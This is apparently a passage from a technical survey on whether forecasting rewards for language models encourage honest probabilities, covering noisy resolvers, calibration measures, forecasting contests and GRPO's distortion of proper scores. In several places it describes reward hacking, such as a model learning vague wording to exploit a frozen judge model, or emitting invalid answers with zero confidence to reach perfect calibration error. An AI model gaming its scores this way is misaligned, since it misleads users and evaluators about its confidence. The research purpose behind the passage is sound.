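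Studies of reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning problems disagree about how much wrong answers in the training data matter. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20 to 30% noise and no safe threshold. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that test performance mostly stayed close to normal at up to 30% noise, although this varied by model and subject. Even the second result gives little reassurance about forecasting, because any share of wrong labels changes which probability earns the most reward, while the correct answer to a mathematics problem can still earn the most reward when a minority of the labels are wrong.

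### Errors that a forecaster can predict

The corrected score of Liu and colleagues also requires that, given the true outcome, the resolver's errors are unrelated to what the forecaster knows. The resolvers in Kota's test would violate this condition, because their combined vote was wrong on 7% of sports questions and 42% of questions about companies, and a forecaster can see which kind of question it is answering. Suppose the designer corrects every score for the average error rate of 17%, and errors are equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no. A forecaster that believes 90% would then get its best expected score by reporting 100% on a sports question and 60% on a question about a company.

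Separate corrections for each subject would fix this example, but a forecaster may recognise much finer patterns in the resolver's errors. One question in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took the absence of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. If a resolver detects only 40% of such obscure events and never records one that didn't happen, a forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely gets its best expected score by reporting 28%. A forecaster built on the same model as the resolver may also misread a source in the same way, in which case the recorded outcome will match its mistake.

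Sometimes people disagree about what the outcome was. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket question, with more than $200 million in trading, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and after a dispute, holders of a cryptocurrency token voted for "No". A model trained on such rulings learns to forecast the vote. It may not be able to adjust for the risk of a dispute far in advance, since the best of four models identified future disputes from the question's rules only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

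A question's wording can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues note that when a language model writes questions from news articles, it often asks about oddly specific events that did happen. A forecaster that recognises this style should answer "yes" more often than the evidence supports. The recorded outcomes are correct, and the forecasts will score well on similar questions. But they will be too high when a user asks about an equally specific event that no article has reported.

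The forecaster has another way to game the score when a judge reads its answer, because the recorded outcome can then depend on the answer's wording as well as the event. For one set of 52,183 training questions, Ye and colleagues had the model write a free-form answer with a confidence level, and a small frozen model, Qwen3-4B, decided whether the answer matched the reference. If the judge tends to accept vague answers, training will favour them, and the stated confidence will become the probability that the judge accepts the answer. Checking a random sample of the judge's decisions before training would miss this problem, because the model develops the wording that exploits the judge only during training.

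## Does rewarding calibration reward honest forecasts?

Rewarding calibration doesn't generally reward honest forecasts. A proper score compares each forecast with its own outcome, while a calibration measure tests a whole set of forecasts together, for example by checking whether 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes this check in the long run, but so do many less informative forecasters. On a finite set of questions, misreporting can often make a forecaster look better calibrated than honesty would.

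The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups forecasts that state the same probability, takes the gap between that probability and the share of events in the group that happened, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nᵣ/n) · |observed frequency at r − r|,

where nᵣ of the n forecasts equal r. Lower is better, as for every measure in this section. Exact repeats are often rare, so testers usually put similar forecasts, such as those between 60% and 70%, in one bin.

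Suppose four independent events have true chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The honest forecasts are all different, so each forms its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Their expected ECE is 0.40. Forecasting 50% every time puts all four events in one group and lowers the expected ECE to 0.16. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecasts as better, with an expected score of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

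Binning reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 questions whose true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 100 questions in each of ten bins, the honest forecaster gets an ECE of about 0.03 from luck alone. Saying 50% every time puts all 1,000 outcomes in one bin, so the luck averages out better and the ECE is about 0.01. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rates for n questions and m bins. The honest forecaster's error shrinks as √(m/n) and the constant forecaster's as 1/√n. More data therefore narrows the gap but never gives the honest forecaster the lower error.

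Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that under ECE and the other calibration measures known before theirs, replacing all the forecasts in a set with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster can therefore use this trick without knowing the true probabilities.

### Offsetting earlier errors

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast has another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with blocks of three events. The first is decided by a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin flips rarely split exactly 50 to 50, so the honest forecaster usually has some calibration error.

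A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the coin event happens, it says 50% for the second event, which it knows won't happen. If the coin event doesn't happen, it forecasts the second event honestly and says 50% for the third, which it knows will happen. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true, and its ECE is always zero.

To measure the incentive, Haghtalab and colleagues compare the honest forecaster with the best possible strategy for someone who knows the distribution of the whole sequence. They add up the penalty over all T questions and call a measure (α, β)-truthful if, for every such distribution,

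expected penalty for honesty ≤ α · (lowest achievable expected penalty) + β.

None of the calibration measures examined comes close to rewarding honest forecasts. In the block example, an honest forecaster's total penalty is of order √T under most of them, while the strategic forecaster's is zero. The gap can be even larger under ECE. If the coins all have slightly different biases, each honest forecast of a coin forms its own group and the total penalty for honesty is about T/6, but the same strategy still reduces the penalty to zero.

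The problem isn't limited to contrived sequences. One of the measures is the smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the forecast:

smooth calibration error = largest value of Σ f(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ),

where pₜ is the forecast, xₜ is the outcome, and f can be any function between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. For any independent events whose chances stay away from 0 and 100%, the honest penalty grows as √T, while some strategy keeps it to a power of log T.

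### The subsampled smooth calibration error

Haghtalab and colleagues propose keeping each question with probability one half, computing the smooth calibration error on the questions kept, and averaging over all possible selections. The forecaster can no longer offset its earlier errors exactly, because it doesn't know which of them will count.

In the block example, this removes the whole benefit, because the strategic forecaster makes twice as many 50% forecasts as the honest one, and randomly dropping some of them adds as much noise as the strategic forecaster avoided. The table gives expected values per question for 100 blocks.

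| Measure | Honest | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.013 | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.013 | 0 |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Brier score | 0.083 | 0.167 |

In general, the new measure is (c, 0)-truthful: the penalty for honest forecasts is at most c times the lowest achievable penalty, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the events or their number. This is a much weaker guarantee than properness. Even if c were 2, a misreport could halve the penalty. The paper doesn't give a value for c, and the constants in its proof multiply to more than 100,000, though the true factor may be far smaller. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the best report can be from the forecaster's belief.

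The possible gain per question from misreporting shrinks as the number of questions, T, grows. The total penalty for honest forecasts is at most of order √T, and no penalty can be negative, so misreporting can gain at most order 1/√T per question.

Proper scores are (1, 0)-truthful, because honesty is always optimal, but Haghtalab and colleagues don't count them as calibration measures. They require a measure to be both complete and sound. It is complete if the penalty per question goes to zero as the number of questions grows for a forecaster who reports the true probability, and sound if the penalty doesn't go to zero for one who is consistently wrong. The Brier score isn't complete, since an honest forecaster of fair coin flips gets 0.25 per question however many flips there are.

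### Measures that protect the user

A low smooth calibration error doesn't guarantee that people who act on the forecasts will do well. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study measures that do. They start with U-calibration. A forecaster's regret under a scoring rule is how much better the best fixed forecast would have scored in hindsight, and the U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. Each rule rewards honesty on its own, but the maximum does not, because which rule gives the largest regret depends on the outcomes.

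Subsampling stops forecasters from offsetting past errors under U-calibration, but two other incentives to misreport remain. One comes from discontinuity, which also affects ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two equally common types of case, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. Forecasting 50% for both gives an ECE of zero. Forecasting 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second is slightly more accurate, but raises the ECE to 0.499.

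Qiao and Zhao show how this kind of jump can give a forecaster a reason to lie. In their sequence, every true chance is very close to 50%. It rises slightly after each event that happens and falls slightly after each one that doesn't, and every step is half the size of the last. In hindsight, some threshold has the chances of all the events that happened below it and those of all the others above it. A user who trusted the honest forecasts and used that threshold to make decisions would have been wrong every time. Honest forecasts receive a penalty proportional to T, while saying 50% throughout keeps the penalty to order √T. They prove that every complete measure with a guarantee for users has a gap this large on some sequence.

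This example requires the chances to be specified very precisely. If they start within one percentage point of 50%, they differ by less than a trillionth of a point after 50 questions. Qiao and Zhao therefore also consider a "smoothed" setting, in which random noise of width c shifts each true chance and the forecaster sees the result.

Noise doesn't remove the other incentive, which is to hedge. Suppose half the events have a 20% chance and the other half 80%, but a forecaster reports 40% and 60%. A user can pay 0.30 for protection against a loss of 1. With honest forecasts, the user buys protection only against the likelier events, at an average cost of 0.25 including losses. With the hedged forecasts, the user always buys it and pays 0.30. The user's regret under U-calibration is still zero, because a fixed forecast of 50% would also have led the user to pay 0.30. On long sequences, the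 hedged forecasts have an expected penalty of almost zero, while the honest ones have a penalty of order √T because of luck in the outcomes, so the forecaster gains by misreporting every probability by 20 points.

Their replacement, the step calibration error, adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a threshold and takes the largest total over all thresholds:

step calibration error = largest value, over a, of |Σ (xₜ − pₜ)|, summing over forecasts pₜ ≤ a.

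The hedged 40% forecasts now receive a penalty proportional to T, because only 20% of those events happen. With subsampling, this measure is truthful up to a constant factor for independent events. In the smoothed setting, the factor grows as √log(1/c), and there is also an additive term that is a power of log(T/c). Reducing the noise from ten points to one raises the bound on the factor by about 40%. The impossibility result still applies to dependent events without noise.

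### Exact truthfulness for a batch of questions

Exact truthfulness is possible when all the forecasts come before any outcome and the events are independent. Hartline and colleagues' measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits the forecasts at a random threshold q between 0 and 1. In each of the two bins, it adds up the errors and squares the total:

ATB = average over q of (1/n²) · [(Σ (r − y) over r < q)² + (Σ (r − y) over r ≥ q)²].

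To see why honesty is optimal, take any bin. If the true probabilities are p, the expected square of its total error is

(Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

Honest forecasts make the first term zero. The second term comes from random variation in the outcomes, and for independent events its total is the same however the forecaster divides the questions between bins. Standard binned measures lack this property because they divide each bin's error by the bin's size, which rewards a forecaster for pooling questions to average out the random variation.

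This guarantee has no approximation factor, so no misreport improves the expected score, whatever the true probabilities, though some can tie with honesty. In the four-event example, the honest forecasts and a constant 50% both have an expected ATB of 0.05. Honesty becomes the only optimum when the tester draws the questions at random, but its advantage over the constant forecast is small. With n questions drawn from those four types, the expected ATB is 0.20/n for honest forecasts and 0.25/n for the constant forecast. At 1,000 questions, the difference is 0.00005, a thousandth of the difference in Brier score. Raising every forecast by five points worsens the expected score by at least 0.00125 under ATB and 0.0025 under Brier. ATB thus penalises a consistent bias about as strongly as the Brier score does, but gives almost no reward for knowing which events are more likely.

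Outcomes must also be independent for ATB to reward honest forecasts. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance but always resolve the same way. Honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0.25. Reporting 21% and 79% lowers it to 0.20, because the two errors then often fall into different bins and are squared separately instead of being added first. Questions about the same election could create this incentive to misreport.

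Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with several possible answers. Testers often check only the probability given to the top answer, which creates another loophole. Suppose an image could belong to any of 100 classes, and the likeliest has a 50% chance. A classifier can give every class 1% and name as its top answer a class whose true chance is 1%. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated, and the outcome varies far less than it would for the honest answer. Adding the error rate divided by n to the squared measure makes honest forecasts optimal again.

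They also compared versions of an image classifier saved during training. Under the usual confidence measure, better versions looked better or worse calibrated depending on whether the tester used 5 bins or 2,000. Under the truthful measures, the trend did not change with the number of bins.

### Approximate truthfulness for a sequence

For sequences of forecasts, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful, even when the events are independent. Its versions of completeness and soundness cover all calibrated and miscalibrated forecasters, not just those who repeat one number. The simplest example has n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. In rare cases, every coin comes up "no". An honest forecaster has then given 50% to n events that didn't happen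 and 100% to n events that did. If it instead keeps forecasting 50% after the coin flips, half of the events happen and it looks perfectly calibrated, so a measure that rewards calibrated records will favour the dishonest forecasts.

Such histories are so rare that the unavoidable gain can be negligible. For 100 questions about fair coins, with penalties between 0 and 1, Gokul and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain that is less than 10⁻³¹. Using less likely events can raise this bound, but for any fixed probability it still shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows. They then construct two measures that are close to exactly truthful. Both start from an existing calibration error, averaged over the questions, and ignore any amount up to a threshold τ.

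The additive version is

max(calibration error − τ, 0).

A calibration penalty is β-additively truthful if honest forecasting has an expected penalty at most β above that of any other strategy. If the penalty applies only when calibration error exceeds a threshold, β can be tiny, because an honest forecaster rarely exceeds it. The clearest bound is for kernel calibration error, which multiplies the errors of every pair of forecasts and gives more weight to pairs with similar forecasts. With 10,000 questions and a threshold of 0.1, misreporting can reduce the expected penalty by at most about one millionth.

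But this guarantee barely limits the misreports themselves. A forecaster could raise every forecast by eight percentage points, or report the average probability every time, and almost always receive no penalty. The measure is approximately proper with a very small ε mainly because it stops penalising most errors.

The multiplicative version restores the penalty by adding a small multiple of the Brier score:

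max(calibration error − τ, 0) + λ · average Brier score.

A score is α-multiplicatively truthful if the expected penalty for honest forecasts is at most α times that for any other strategy. For this score, α is about 1.00004 with 10,000 questions and both τ and λ set to 0.1. The Brier term also limits the distortion. By the argument Gokul and colleagues use to prove the bound on α, the forecasts of any strategy that does at least as well as honesty have a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.3 percentage points from the true probabilities. Both guarantees hold even when events are dependent, provided that the forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

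### Calibration as a reward and as a diagnostic

In this last construction, the Brier term provides nearly all the incentive for honesty. The calibration term lets the measure go to zero for calibrated forecasts and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones. A tester may want this property in a diagnostic, but a training reward doesn't need it, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which forecast is best.

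The Brier score already penalizes miscalibration. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the expected Brier score is the average squared calibration gap plus the uncertainty that remains within each group. A forecaster can reduce the first part by correcting its bias and the second by distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones, but a calibration score alone rewards only the correction of bias.

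Developers often combine a proper score with a calibration penalty. *ESD* (2023), for example, describes training classifiers on the log score plus a weighted calibration penalty. If honest forecasts don't minimize the expected penalty, adding it can reward misreporting. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and ten bins, forecasting 50% on every question worsens the Brier score by 0.083 and improves the ECE by about 0.02, so it would beat honest forecasting only if the ECE had a weight of about 4 or more. With 100 questions per batch, a weight of about 1.2 would be enough. Smaller weights could still encourage the model to pool some of its forecasts.

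Training directly on ECE also has practical problems. *h-calibration* (2025) reports an experiment that used binned ECE to train a correction for the probabilities of two image classifiers. Neither classifier's ECE improved significantly on test data, and one classifier's ECE fell only on the training data.

ECE is more useful for checking a model that was not trained or selected using ECE, as long as the tester also reports a proper score and compares the ECE with the error that chance alone would produce. A near-zero ECE alone can be meaningless. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier could look well calibrated by giving its overall accuracy as its top probability on every question, even though this would not distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. In one experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence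 almost every time, which resulted in an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of zero.

Choosing whichever saved version of a model has the lowest ECE creates a weaker form of the same incentive, since it favours versions that pool their forecasts. A proper score is safer for this choice. For a separate check on bias, ATB is better than ECE if the questions are roughly independent and the model made all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes.

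## What happens when only the best-scoring forecaster is rewarded?

A proper score encourages honesty when the forecaster's reward rises steadily with the score. Many contests add up each entrant's scores and give a prize only to the highest total. An entrant then wants the best chance of finishing first, and a report that lowers its expected score can improve that chance.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) with two forecasters predicting one event. The first believes it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. By reporting 91% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%. The misreport worsens their expected Brier score by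 only 0.012.

In practice, some forecasters choose their submissions to improve their chance of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He modelled the games and what the other entrants would probably submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

### Why variance matters

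If an event has a true chance p and the report is r, the variance of the Brier score is

(1 − 2r)² · p(1 − p),

a formula that also appears in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). A report of 50% always scores 0.25, while a report of 0 or 100% scores either 0 or 1. Extreme reports therefore make an entrant's total less predictable, which helps an entrant who is behind. Moderate reports make it more predictable, which helps one who is ahead. Monroe and colleagues compare this to sport, where the losing team tries long shots and the winning team slows the game down.

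Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100%, which can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

With enough rivals, forecasters can exaggerate all the way to certainty. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds that when there are many forecasters relative to the number of events, they concentrate on guessing the exact outcomes. The paper predicts that each will draw one complete set of outcomes from its beliefs and report it with certainty. The winner is whoever guessed right, so the winning report reveals little about the underlying probabilities.

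### Why leaders hedge

Monroe and colleagues use a simple model to show that having many events need not make entrants roughly honest, contrary to a common belief among contest organisers. There are m independent yes/no events, each with a true chance of either 90% or 10%. One forecaster knows which, and the others know only that the two are equally likely, so they believe 50% for every event. To simplify the arithmetic, we can label the likelier outcome of each event "yes", so the informed forecaster always believes 90%.

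The proof is geometric. A list of m forecasts is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the actual outcomes are one of the cube's corners. The total Brier score is the squared distance between the two, so the entrant closest to the corner wins. If an entrant reports r on every event and a share s of the events happen, its average Brier score is

(r − s)² + s(1 − s).

The second term is the same for everyone, so the report nearest to s wins. If the rivals all report 50%, an honest report of 90% wins when s is above 70%, and a hedged report of 70% wins when s is above 60%. The hedged report therefore wins whenever the honest one would, and also when s is between 60% and 70%.

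The full theorem allows every entrant's reports to differ slightly from its beliefs. When s is at least 70%, the hedged report is closer to the outcomes than any rival report near 50%. When s is at most 70%, it is closer than any report near 90%, so it wins whenever such a report would have. In Monroe and colleagues' example, an entrant has a belief of 0.9 and there are at least 32 events. Moving every report by 0.2 then beats any strategy that stays within a root-mean-square distance of 0.04 from the belief, provided the rivals also stay that close to theirs. So there is no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no entrant would want to change alone) in which every entrant stays that close to its beliefs, however many events there are.

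But the leader gains very little by hedging. With 32 events and rivals at 50%, an honest report wins about 99.92% of the time and a hedged report wins more than 99.999% of the time. With 100 events, an honest report fails to win less than once in ten million contests. With more events, the contest becomes approximately proper, because misreporting gains almost nothing, but it doesn't become approximately truthful. The best report can even move further from the leader's belief than 70% is. Against rivals who all say 50%, a report of 51% wins whenever more than 50.5% of the events happen.

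This matters to an organiser who wants to use the forecasts, but much less to one who only wants to identify the best forecaster. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough events, the best forecaster still gets the highest total score in at least one equilibrium.

When there are few events, the leader may exaggerate instead. With one event and one uninformed rival, the informed forecaster reports 100% in equilibrium, while the rival picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster then wins 70% of the time. Monroe and colleagues leave open what the equilibrium is for three or more events.

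### Two evenly matched forecasters

Monroe and colleagues also prove a positive result for two forecasters who are uncertain about each other's reports and about who will win. Each forecaster's chance of winning is then nearly linear in their score on any one question, so maximising the chance of winning is almost the same as maximising the expected score.

Let β be the slope of that line and ε the furthest the true curve departs from it. Misreporting by d reduces the chance of winning by at least βd² through the lower expected score, and gains at most 2ε from the curvature. The best report therefore satisfies

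|r − p| ≤ √(2ε/β).

The bound shrinks as m^(−1/4) while the two remain evenly matched, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many events.

The conditions are hard to meet, because each forecaster must think its chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, and the difference between the two total scores must have a standard deviation above 4. If the forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points and the outcome variance is 0.20, reaching that standard deviation takes about 900 questions. For both forecasters to have a realistic chance of winning over that many questions, their expected Brier scores can differ by only about 0.004 per question. A fixed difference in skill will eventually violate the first condition as the number of questions grows.

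The proof doesn't cover contests with three or more forecasters, where each has to beat the best of the others. This encourages exaggeration even when all are equally skilled. Monroe and colleagues think this explains why skilled forecasters exaggerate in real contests, and suggest showing entrants less of the leaderboard, because those who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

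### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner by a deterministic rule, honest reporting cannot be strictly best for every belief. Once the rivals' reports are fixed, a forecaster's report only determines the set of outcomes in which they win. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many possible beliefs, so some false reports must do exactly as well as honest ones.

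Their solution is a lottery based on an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*: pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so honesty remains optimal. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) · (own score − average score of the others).

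In the first example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. Honesty is best, but the lottery hardly distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. No one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a contest with 100 entrants, even if the lottery averages the scores from many events.

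To improve the best forecaster's chance of winning, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. That chance approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honest reporting remains exactly optimal if each forecaster believes that the events are independent and that one event's outcome and reports carry no information about another's.

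Rafael Frongillo and three colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021, which *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* extends. In its best-known version, each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(η · total score).

A small η limits the effect of any one question, so the chance of winning is again nearly linear in the score on that question. When events are independent and η is below 1/3, the best reports are within 4η of the forecaster's beliefs.

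| Method | Are honest reports best? | Growth in events needed with n forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Not in general | log n, if everyone is honest anyway |
| One lottery per event | Yes, if events are independent | n log n |
| Exponential weights | Approximately, within 4η | log n |

Going from 10 to 1,000 forecasters multiplies the number of events needed by about 300 with separate lotteries, but only by 3 with exponential weights. The published formula still requires about 66,000 independent events to guarantee a 95% chance of picking, from 100 forecasters, one whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the best, while limiting distortion to five percentage points. If each event can be strongly correlated with a block of b events, the number needed for this guarantee grows as b². For blocks of ten perfectly correlated events, the formula requires 100 times as many events, although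 ten times as many would contain the same number of independent outcomes.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends the separate lotteries to the case where someone chooses a forecaster for each new question. Under this method, honesty is exactly optimal even for forecasters who care about being chosen much later. After T questions, the average loss exceeds that of always using the best of N forecasters by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(N/T).

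Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used either kind of lottery, and one reason they give is that people dislike random winners. Their deterministic alternative scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' reports, weighted to fit the actual outcomes. Someone who gave 6% to an event with a true chance of 5% is then less likely to lose just because the event happened. In tests on real forecasting data, this score predicted performance on other questions better than the usual score did. They prove that scoring against the true probabilities can make honesty an equilibrium, but have no such proof for the combined reports that the method uses.

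### Selecting a model that isn't trying to win

All these results assume that forecasters choose their reports to win. A developer choosing among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) scores forecasts that the models have already made, so being ahead does not lead a checkpoint to hedge. Witkowski and colleagues point out that picking the top scorer in this setting is like standard machine learning practice, and with enough questions the chosen forecaster will be nearly as accurate on new questions as the best one available.

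With too few questions, a checkpoint that gives distorted forecasts can still score best by luck. Suppose one checkpoint reports the true probabilities and twenty others each add their own random errors, typically of five percentage points. On 965 independent questions, the number in Turtel and colleagues' test set, each of the twenty has about a 4% chance of beating the accurate checkpoint. The chance that at least one does is 57%. With four times as many questions, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

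Adding more questions doesn't help the best forecaster win if they all depend on the same event. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* describes a set of events that either all have a 25% chance or all have a 75% chance, with both possibilities equally likely. A perfect forecaster says 50% for every event. On a long list of such events, it will almost certainly lose to one of two rivals, one that always says 25% and one that always says 75%. A developer who keeps the top scorer will therefore keep a model that committed to one possibility, even though it did so without any aim of winning. If this habit carries over to new questions, the model will be overconfident there too. Paleka and colleagues warn that the best way to top a forecasting benchmark may be to guess the winner of an election and base every related forecast on that guess.

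The contest analysis applies more directly when people submit models to a leaderboard and adjust their forecasts to improve their rank, as Landgraf did. Entrants may also be able to choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 has an incentive to skip every question with a 20% to 80% chance of resolving yes, even if they know that chance exactly. Requiring answers to all questions removes this incentive.

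### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

With an ordinary reward, GRPO isn't a contest, even though it favours answers that score above their group's average. If each answer's reward depends only on that answer and the outcome, subtracting the group's average reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, provided the program doesn't also divide by the spread of the group's rewards.

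*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the comparison does change the objective when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. The average update then combines the answer's expected reward with −1/(K − 1) times its effect on the others' total reward, where K is the group size. Raising the whole group's total reward would require a multiplier of +1. Because the multiplier is negative, an answer benefits from lowering the others' rewards, so the answers compete in a zero-sum tournament.

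Suppose a designer rewards each forecast by the share of its group that it beats on the Brier score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the higher of any two reports wins 70% of the time, so training pushes every report towards 100%. With a group of K forecasts, GRPO strengthens this pressure by a factor of K/(K − 1), which is 2 for a group of two.

The tournament can also spoil a reward designed to encourage honest sampling. One example is a group version of the sampled Brier score that Shao and colleagues used. It gives each answer 2 points for matching the outcome, minus the share of the other answers that agree with it. The group's average reward is highest when the model samples at the true probabilities. Gao and colleagues analyse the same reward with known target probabilities in place of the outcome, which gives the same average update. For an event with a 70% chance, their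 formula gives these sampling probabilities at the end of training:

| Answers per group | GRPO | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% |
| 8 | 97% | 70% |
| Very many | 90% | 70% |

They tested the prediction on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, which had to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. The target was the distribution of real answers in that country. Before GRPO training, the model's squared error was 0.20. GRPO with two answers per question raised it to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the same answer. With four or eight answers per question, the error was 0.18. Their correction, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to about 0.08 for every number of answers tested.

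Team-GRPO credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward. For the sampled Brier score, multiplying the penalty for agreement by 3 in groups of four, or by 7/3 in groups of eight, has the same effect. No multiplier works in groups of two, because both answers receive the same penalty and it cancels when GRPO compares their rewards.

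## Does reinforcement learning preserve the incentive of a proper reward?

Reinforcement learning preserves the incentive of a proper reward if its average update points towards a higher expected score. Several common training practices violate this condition because they rescale the score or add something to it. The best-documented case is the standard version of GRPO, which can push forecasts towards 0 or 100% even when the reward is strictly proper.

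### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO compares a group of G answers to the same question, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The result is called the answer's advantage, and training makes the answer's text more or less likely in proportion to it.

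Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average reward of the G sampled answers multiplies the average update by exactly 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. With eight answers, the update loses an eighth of its size. It shrinks because each answer's own reward counts for 1/G of the average subtracted from it. The rest of the average comes from the other answers, and subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the answer doesn't favour any answer over another.

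Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction. In the earlier example, a model forecasts 50%, 60% and 80%. Suppose the event has a true chance of 70% and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows each forecast's advantage if the event happens, if it doesn't, and on average.

| Forecast | Average subtracted: yes | no | mean | Also divided: yes | no | mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
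| 50% | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.02 | −1.16 | +1.02 | −0.51 |
| 60% | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| 80% | +0.11 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +1.28 | −1.36 | +0.49 |

The true probability is 70%, so before the division, forecasts of 60% and 80% do equally well on average, as they should. Compared with the 60% forecast, the 80% forecast loses more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. The division nearly equalises the gain and the loss. Because the event happens more often than not, 80% then scores far better on average than 60%.

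The division does less harm on math problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the G answers to a problem are right, the division changes the strength of the update from k(G − k)/G² to its square root. With eight attempts, the update for a problem solved once is 66% as strong as the update for a problem solved four times, compared with 44% without the division. Very hard and very easy problems gain weight, but the right answer to each problem still earns the highest reward. Forecasting questions are different because the same evidence can precede either outcome, and the division weights the two outcomes differently.

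### The shifted target

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's forecasts would receive if the event happened, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it didn't. Among questions with a true chance p, a share p of the updates come from events that happened, and the program divides these by σ₁. It divides the rest by σ₀. The average update therefore points the same way as an undivided update for events with a different chance,

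p* = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

If the spread is twice as large for "no" as for "yes", a true 0.7 chance of "yes" becomes a target of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the target is each outcome's probability divided by the spread of its scores (plus the tiny constant), with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The target matches the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal. Their proof assumes large groups and answers that all use the same evidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already derived an approximate version for yes/no questions.

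Properness itself makes the spreads unequal. For an honest report of r to be optimal, a small increase must bring no gain on average. What it earns when the event happens, multiplied by r, must equal what it loses otherwise, multiplied by 1 − r. The score therefore responds r/(1 − r) times as strongly to a small change when the event doesn't happen, which is 2.3 times at 70%. If the model's forecasts all lie close to r, the spreads of their scores have the same ratio, and the formula for the target becomes

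odds of p* = (odds of p) × (odds of r).

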